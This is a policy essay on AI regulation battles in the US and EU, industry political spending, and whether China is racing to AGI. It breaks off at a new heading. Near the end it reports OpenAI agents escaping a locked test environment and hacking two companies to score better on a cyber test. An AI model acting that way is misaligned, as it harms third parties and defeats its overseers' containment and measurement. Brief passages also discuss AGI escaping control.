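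Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI wouldn't stop advancing while Washington looked for a consensus. Anthropic was using a claim about how soon powerful AI will arrive to argue for regulation. David Sacks, while he was still at the White House, accused the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". His complaint was based on party and ideology rather than competition with China.

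Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The argument about China was, if anything, more persuasive in 2025, because DeepSeek's success had alarmed Washington that January. The biggest change was in the bill, which suggests that SB 1047 failed largely because of what it required.

### A federal ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. This kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to keep the moratorium and argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Altman had told Cruz's committee in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulations, an objection about cost that doesn't depend on competition with China.

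In a New York Times article in June, Amodei opposed the moratorium as too blunt. He argued that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so nobody could know what the country would need in ten. He suggested a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test for dangerous abilities. His argument relied more directly on a forecast of powerful AI than any other chief executive's in these debates, and he reached the opposite conclusion from Cruz.

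Other opponents included Republican governors, who didn't want Washington to take away their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and Nashville's musicians, whom a Tennessee law shields from AI imitations of their voices. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin understates support for the proposal, because even Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise he had reached with Blackburn collapsed. Still, a substantial number of Republicans had heard that state laws would help China and decided that states' rights or children's safety mattered more.

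Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025 and failed again. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that they had twice attached it to unrelated legislation without success, and that by March 2026 they wanted to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety. Attaching a measure to a popular bill is a normal tactic in Congress, but people also do this when they doubt that the measure would pass alone.

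### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. In the order, he also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) write in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, answered that an executive order can't block states. Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

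The order is the clearest case of a government adopting the industry's argument, but it's hard to tell how much the argument contributed to the decision. The administration already had close ties to technology investors and disliked what it saw as left-wing bias in state laws. In the same month, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. An administration mainly afraid of Chinese AI would have had trouble justifying both decisions, unless it shared Sacks's view of chip exports.

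The argument has had mixed effects. The Justice Department and xAI had sued over Colorado's AI Act before the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law that relies mostly on notifying people when AI is used. The lawsuits may have helped bring about the change, but Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the cost of the original law since they passed it. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

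### Preemption in exchange for rules

In June 2026 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, while leaving them free to regulate how people use it. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or AI acting without meaningful human oversight.

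The lawmakers then split the draft into separate bills. The one on the most powerful models, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the plan would see the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized". Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI" (full statement in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A year earlier, politicians had used almost the same phrase to defend a moratorium that blocked state laws without replacing them.

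Trade groups and think tanks mostly made an economic case for preemption. CCIA's chief economist estimated that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation and hurt the "global competitiveness of the American AI ecosystem", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). These arguments don't depend on AGI or a decisive advantage, and they would apply equally well to cars or medicines. That makes them easier to defend than the race argument, but they also justify much less, since saving billions of dollars a year isn't a good enough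 reason to accept a catastrophe.

The November elections changed the bill more than any argument about China had. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that made the bill a minimum standard, leaving stricter state laws in force. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. A minimum standard would give the industry some certainty about what it must do in every state, but state laws would still differ.

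### The RAISE Act and Alex Bores

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The original version also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

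The people who said that state laws would hold America back failed to stop the RAISE Act but may have helped to weaken it. Companies' complaints about having to follow different rules in different states could also explain the weakening, since copying California was the simplest way to address them.

The dispute then shifted from the law to its author, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. His main outside opponent was Leading the Future, a group set up in August 2025 to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its money comes from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the group planned to spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress.

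Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and counted $21.3 million from the two sides combined. On either count, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. He also had well-known rivals, including a grandson of President Kennedy. An earlier poll for Public First's nonprofit had put Bores narrowly ahead after nearly $2 million of attack ads, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported. The attacks may have decided the race after that poll, but his defeat doesn't show that New Yorkers rejected the RAISE Act.

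### The money on both sides

Both groups work mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. Super PACs have to name their donors, but the nonprofits attached to them usually don't, so public filings show only part of the money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | One light federal framework in place of state laws | Stricter AI rules, and no federal ban on state laws |
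| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, when two races were still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future reported to the Federal Election Commission that it received $50.3 million between its founding and the end of 2025 and had $39.3 million left. According to NOTUS, the group also said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million over the same period. The larger figure includes money raised by nonprofits, and perhaps pledges, so news reports that describe it as the super PAC's own money can be misleading. By the end of March 2026 the super PAC had raised $75.5 million. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each and the Brockmans $12.5 million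 each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), so those four people had supplied more than 99% of the super PAC's money.

Leading the Future passes much of its money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's preemption framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

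OpenAI says it is independent of the group, but its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors, and its policy chief helped to conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First's super PACs. Anthropic (2026) said it made the gift because of the risks of misuse and of AI systems escaping their users' control. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back candidates. Anthropic (2026) said in July, when it gave another $20 million, that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for the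 group's educational work, other donors' money can go to campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network, according to Sledge.

Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. That seems too high, because Anthropic had announced only one of its two gifts by then. Much of the rest came from people who haven't been named. Since the group campaigns for transparency from AI companies, it could reasonably disclose more about its own donors.

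Meta has its own super PACs, one for California and another for state candidates elsewhere. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker, had found only $1.9 million of spending by them by 22 June. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive, Doug Kelly, has gone further than most in connecting regulation with China. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was meant to stop Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". The accusation doesn't show whether the rules Sanders wanted would be good ones.

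### What voters heard

Very little of this money bought ads about superintelligence, China or preemption. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that the industry's ads usually avoided its main issues. Two examples come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while an ad in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober, whom the same network supported, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's side ran similar ads. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican it backed, quoted Trump saying she would never let voters down.

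The ads could still help in a primary that few people followed. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed". But Aaron Flint, the Republican the network backed in Montana, lost in November, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

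Leading the Future backed 41 winners out of 48 candidates, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In the most expensive of these races, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Some of the winners may also disappoint the group. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI regulation.

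Public First can point to the House victories of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law. But Democrats won almost everywhere in November, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost. Many voters were also angry about data centres and jobs, which have little to do with safety plans for frontier models. Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign, so his victory at least shows that writing such laws is no longer an obvious political handicap.

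The elections provide better evidence of how well the race argument works with the public. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, as saying that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Joynes had no obvious reason to exaggerate her own party's failure. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A promise that America will have more AI than China is unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to harm them.

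The argument may still work on legislators, because the industry doesn't need to persuade many of them to block a law. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The 60-vote requirement also makes it hard for the industry to get preemption, so it can use the threat of China much more easily to block a new law than to pass one.

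### The delay in Europe

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay parts of the EU's AI Act by two years. Most were chief executives speaking for themselves, though trade groups had also asked for a delay. The executives said that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete, an argument that didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. They were thinking of American rivals as much as Chinese ones.

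The Commission first said there would be no pause, but in November 2025 it proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a law amending several others. The final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

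The executives got most of what they wanted, partly because standards bodies were late in writing the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show that their high-risk systems complied. Enforcing the duties on time would have meant punishing companies for failing to meet requirements that nobody had finished explaining. The American government was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. The rules that the EU postponed had little to do with superintelligence. It left in place the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which were the rules most closely related to superintelligence. Those duties had applied since August 2025 and include assessing the most capable models for systemic risks.

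## Whether China is in the same race and whether lighter rules would help win it

Americans who use the race argument against AI rules claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and that safety rules would slow American developers enough for China to succeed. Either claim could be true without the other. China might be trying to get there first even if the rules would delay American companies by only a few days. It might also have no interest in superintelligence and still overtake the United States if the rules slowed American developers enough.

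### What the Chinese government has published

China's fullest statement of what it wants from AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which its cabinet, the State Council, released in August 2025. Most of the goals concern the use of AI. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and it wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Its examples include crop breeding, farm machinery, elder care, disaster warnings and public tenders. As Transformer points out, the document mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

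China also wants better models. The State Council asks for new model architectures, Chinese AI chips, breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and faster scientific discovery, and it wants AI to help protect national security. A government aiming at AGI would need all of these, but so would one that mainly wanted better factories and hospitals.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026 and mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. The wording is cautious. After encouraging AI agents, robots and other technologies, the government says it will explore pathways towards general AI, but that passage gives no date, budget or definition. A separate list of brain science projects includes a brain-inspired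 general intelligence system. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report leaves out AGI. She infers that officials think AGI is worth researching but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

People also disagree about how to translate the Chinese term, 通用人工智能. It can mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a system that matches the human mind. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says that Chinese AI plans have used the phrase since 2017. Another replies that the 2017 document wasn't a five-year plan, and that five-year plans usually affect who gets promoted. If so, the phrase now matters more to officials, whichever translation is better. The English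 term is also unclear, because American companies disagree about what AGI means.

Chinese planners tend to describe AI as a general-purpose technology. Transformer reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that Beijing prioritizes using AI broadly over focusing exclusively on the most advanced systems.

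But a government can think of AI in this way and still compete fiercely. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology leading a new round of technological revolution and industrial change. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous one. Martin Chorzempa, who counted the mentions for DigiChina, also found military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He thinks the American AI Action Plan is strikingly similar in this respect.

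China is therefore competing with the United States, and says so. Whether it is racing depends on the definition. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else. They also require a finish line, which for them is a decisive strategic advantage, so they say there is no such thing as a GDP race. By this definition, China's published plans do not amount to a race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think anyone had started one when they wrote.

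### Who says there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He finds it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori and colleagues), but he disputes the claim that China is already trying to become that leader.

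A fair amount of evidence supports his view. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Transformer, drawing partly on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. Local governments have scattered it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's collection that they rushed to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard for demand. The five-year plan aims to make better use of these data centres by pooling their computing power in a national network. It also calls for feasibility studies of very large clusters, so this evidence could weaken within a few years.

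Most of the evidence that China is in the same race comes from the heads of its AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. The chief executive of Alibaba has called AGI his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite, and the head of Zhipu has similar ambitions. Transformer replies that these companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison is fair for Zhipu but not for Alibaba, which can pay for AI out of its profits from online shopping and cloud computing.

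Some prominent Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and argues that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A lab that follows his advice will spend its money on robots, and American officials who measure the race by the size of data centres might overlook it.

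*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a newsletter essay, warns that what China says may not reflect what it focuses on. Published plans can't rule out a larger, secret programme, though it would need a great many advanced chips, which are what Chinese developers lack most. The essay's better argument is that China's present lack of interest in superintelligence may not last, because the Communist Party is very good at redirecting money once it sees a strategic opportunity. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race may persuade China to join one.

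China could also catch up without any such decision. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander, relying mostly on personal conversations, describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it will smuggle chips, copy American advances and accept models one or two years behind. It hopes to win by putting those models into factories, robots, drones and missile systems sooner than America does.

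If Alexander is right, America could lose a great deal to a rival that never tried to build superintelligence. In that case, how Chinese labs make progress matters more to the debate about rules than China's motives do. Rules that slow American labs would also slow Chinese labs if they progress mainly by copying American work, but would let them gain ground if they progress mainly on their own.

### How far ahead the United States is

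Recent estimates of the lead range from four months to two years, largely because they measure different things.

| Source | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research institute | 4 months | How long open-weight models take to match the scores of the best models |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 4 to 7 months | Ability on cyber tasks |
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months | His overall judgement of the American lead over China |
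| Alexander | 1 to 2 years | What ten times as much computing power is worth in time |

Epoch's figure is the easiest to check, but it compares types of model rather than countries. It is a rough guide to China because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would become a worse guide if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, and Chorzempa notes that nothing in the five-year plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from doing so.

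Public test scores may also understate how far China is behind. American companies sometimes use a new model privately for months before they release it, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If a Chinese model matches the best *released* American model after four months, and the Americans already have a successor that they will release three months later, the real gap is nearer seven months. That alone could explain the difference between Epoch's figure and Amodei's. *Contra Scott* adds that products from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers lag further behind their American counterparts than the underlying models do.

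The British institute's range covers only hacking, but that is where a lead of a few months is most clearly useful to a country.

Alexander's estimate is an outlier because he bases it on an input, computing power. He starts from America's tenfold advantage and works out how much earlier that should let Americans train a given model. If his conversion is right, Chinese labs are doing better than one would expect from their chips. They may be copying American models, tuning their own to do well on popular tests, or both. Either would narrow the gap in scores more than the gap in ability to make the next advance.

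### What a six-week delay would cost

Suppose a safety rule makes an American company hold back a new model for six weeks. That delay is about 12% of a twelve-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead, or 34% of the four-month lead that Epoch estimates. These percentages sound like a strong argument against the rule, because no politician would want to defend giving up a quarter of the country's lead.

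They are correct as arithmetic but they assume that China keeps moving at full speed while America waits. If Chinese developers rely on American releases, it won't. Imagine that they match each American model six months after it comes out, by training their own models on its answers. When the release is six weeks late, their copy will be six weeks late too, and the lead will still be six months. (Stolen model weights would be different. A thief who can take a model from inside the company doesn't have to wait for the release, so a delay would simply help him.)

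The percentages are also misleading if the supply of chips determines how fast AI advances. A company that delays a release can still use its chips to test the model, serve existing customers or train the next model, and the delay doesn't give China any more chips. The company does lose six weeks of revenue from the new model, which may eventually reduce what it can spend on computing power.

The effect of a six-week testing rule depends largely on whether the company can train its next model while it tests the current one. If it can, it stays six weeks behind where it would have been, however many models it releases. If it has to stop all development during each test and it releases two models a year, it loses 12 weeks every year, and a six-month lead disappears in a little over two years. That would be a serious handicap against a rival that was progressing on its own.

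People who expect recursive self-improvement have another reason to object. If AI took over the research and its capability doubled every month, it would be about 2.6 times as capable after six weeks. A country six months ahead could wait that long and keep its lead, but a country one month ahead would fall behind unless the other side waited too.

None of the main state laws in force imposes a delay like this. For example, a company can meet all of SB 53's requirements without postponing a release.

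### What the rules themselves cost

Alexander estimates the cost of such laws. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large developer to do the same work, because it pays higher salaries. He puts the cost of training OpenAI's next major model at $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would cost at most about a thousandth as much.

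He then asked people who work at AI companies whether that was right. They said most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested estimating it at 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way to check where chips are, which he hears safety campaigners will ask for next. If training costs 2% more, an American company with ten times the computing power of its Chinese rival can train a model about 9.8 times as large.

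Alexander doesn't convert the 2% loss into time, but we can do so from his figures. He equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. Since equal multiples correspond to equal amounts of time on this scale, a 2% loss is equivalent to a little under 1% of that period, or three to six days. A six-week delay would be at least six times as long as the setback from everything in his estimate, so delay is a stronger objection to safety rules than the cost of testing.

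Several of his assumptions look doubtful. If a training run costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same tests come to 1% of its cost, before any allowance for complexity. His figure for the next round of rules is close to a guess, and he admits that he doesn't know the details. Checking the location of chips, for example, might mean changing how companies design and sell them, and much of that cost wouldn't appear in a training run's budget.

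*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* focuses on friction inside companies. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but the essay claims that the department slows the business by far more than that. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure the slowdown, and Alexander's 1% already includes some allowance for complexity and delay. The essay also concedes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth having.

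The most serious objection is that rules accumulate. Financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after 2001 both grew from a few sensible measures into something much larger. Alexander considers a case in which ten rules each raise training costs by 10%. Together they would multiply those costs by about 2.6, reduce a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold and, by his conversion, shorten the lead by five to ten months. That would eliminate most or all of the lead under several of the estimates above. His conclusion about current bills would still hold, but people who want much heavier rules can't rely on it.

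Chips make a larger difference than any of this. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China. By Alexander's conversion, a fall from ten times to twice would eventually shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months. The effect would be gradual, because each year's sales add to an existing stock of chips. Alexander wrote before the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

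Alexander also distinguishes rules on training models from rules on using them, and takes the second kind more seriously. Colorado's original AI Act would have made schools, hospitals and businesses assess their systems every year for discrimination and offer appeals against AI decisions. A small business might respond by not using AI. China's State Council measures success largely by how widely people use AI, so laws like Colorado's affect the contest China says it is in. The first draft of the Great American AI Act took nearly the opposite approach, leaving states free to regulate use but not development.

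Safety rules could even help America stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking the location of chips would make them harder to smuggle. *Contra Scott* responds that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. Better security also wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from using fraudulent accounts to query an American model and training its own model on the answers. Chip tracking seems more promising, because smuggling is one of the main ways China gets advanced chips.

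### The case against deregulating to win

Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security, but he argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three premises are true, and he rejects all three.

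Abiri disputes the claim that extra speed produces a lasting lead, arguing that AI spreads too quickly and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These figures come from Stanford University's AI Index and are based on a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They show that users came to like Chinese chatbots' answers nearly as much as American ones, but not that China could build the next frontier model. Still, every measured time gap between the two countries' systems is under a year, and nobody has shown that a few weeks gained through deregulation would last.

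If AI does spread that quickly, that also limits what American rules can achieve. A law that keeps a dangerous ability out of American models may only delay its arrival until a Chinese open-weight model has it. A four-month delay is long enough to fix a lot of software, but not to prepare a country for a new kind of biological weapon.

Abiri disputes the claim that rules slow innovation down a great deal. He says that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about who is liable can paralyse them, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that most of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. Cars are a doubtful comparison for AI, because emissions standards helped to create demand for a new product, whereas a test for dangerous abilities doesn't give customers anything new to buy. A review he cites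 found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and this more modest claim is probably a better guide to AI.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in DigiChina's collection that driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, although American companies began experimenting years earlier. She attributes this partly to Chinese regulators, who set up test zones and wrote rules on liability and insurance. But she says China has been permissive towards generative AI, stepping in only when problems become visible. Her evidence supports well-timed rules rather than heavy rules or no rules at all.

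China also regulates AI developers, through a system of security assessments and registration that the State Council says it wants to improve. Those rules have different aims from American safety bills, and political control is one of them. But their existence answers a complaint by David Sacks, who said that President Biden's executive order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

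Abiri argues that getting ahead without safeguards makes the country less safe. He says it makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, later helps small groups make biological weapons, and in the long run encourages companies to deploy AGI that they can't control. The best of the safeguards he defends work no matter who built the model. For example, if laboratories that sell DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, they can stop a terrorist who used a Chinese or an American model. Rules that apply only to American developers protect against fewer threats, though they cover today's most capable models.

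The argument for deregulation depends on all three premises, so Abiri only has to refute one. He is most convincing on the first and least convincing on the second, where he has to generalise from well-designed rules to the rules legislators actually write.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant their opponents more than Abiri does. For the sake of argument, they accept that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security and prosperity depend on who controls it, and that a rival is racing too or probably will. They still conclude that racing is a mistake, because it makes several catastrophes more likely. A rushed AGI might escape control, or its owner might use it to seize power. A rival might start a war to prevent that. Societies might also break down under too many rapid changes, or hand over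 so many decisions to AI that people could no longer take them back. These dangers have different causes, so finding one far-fetched is no reason to dismiss the others. Later in the paper, they question whether AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else and whether rivals are in fact racing.

They illustrate the choice with a table of payoffs. The first two rows below contain their numbers, and only the order of those numbers matters. The last row shows what happens if the added danger from racing lowers the racer's payoff by 1.5 points.

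| What one country does | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with no added danger | 4 | 2 |
| Races, with added danger | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without the added danger, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is how supporters of racing see the situation. With the added danger, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. Racing would be a mistake in both cases only if the danger took away more than 2 points.

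So unless the danger is very large, the right choice depends on what the rival will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its rival's choice. The evidence about China's aims supports them for now. If Beijing isn't yet racing to AGI, an American decision to race could prompt the Chinese effort it was meant to counter.

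Supporters of racing argue, with good reason, that if China races anyway, Americans will be exposed to the danger of a Chinese AGI escaping control whether or not the United States holds back. Holding back would avoid only the danger added by American haste, and the United States would lose any influence that a lead would have given it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge an argument that safety research depends on having advanced models to study, and perhaps to do some of the research. If that is right, a country that stops building better models also slows the research that might make them safe.

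The remaining problem is trust, because an American government that held back would want to know that China was doing the same, and neither side can easily see what the other is training. Friendlier public statements might help a little. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is only one conversation, and a friendlier plan still wouldn't have let anyone check what Chinese data centres were training.

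The more a rule slows American companies, the more the United States has to trust China to accept similar limits. If publishing a safety plan and testing for dangerous abilities set an American company back by a few days, the United States can require them whatever China does. A year without training new models would require more trust. Even Pause AI, which Alexander describes as the most extreme organisation campaigning for a halt, primarily asks for an international treaty that China would have to sign.

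## The same leaders asking for rules and a slower pace in 2026

In May 2025 Sam Altman told senators that requiring developers to vet AI systems before release would be "disastrous". In November 2026 he proposed a limit on how intelligent anyone's AI systems, including his own, may become. Anthropic also asked the Senate only for voluntary testing standards in December 2025, but within a year its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted a law that could block a release and slow down AI that builds AI.

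In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test.

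Altman called the July incident the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

### From disclosure to testing

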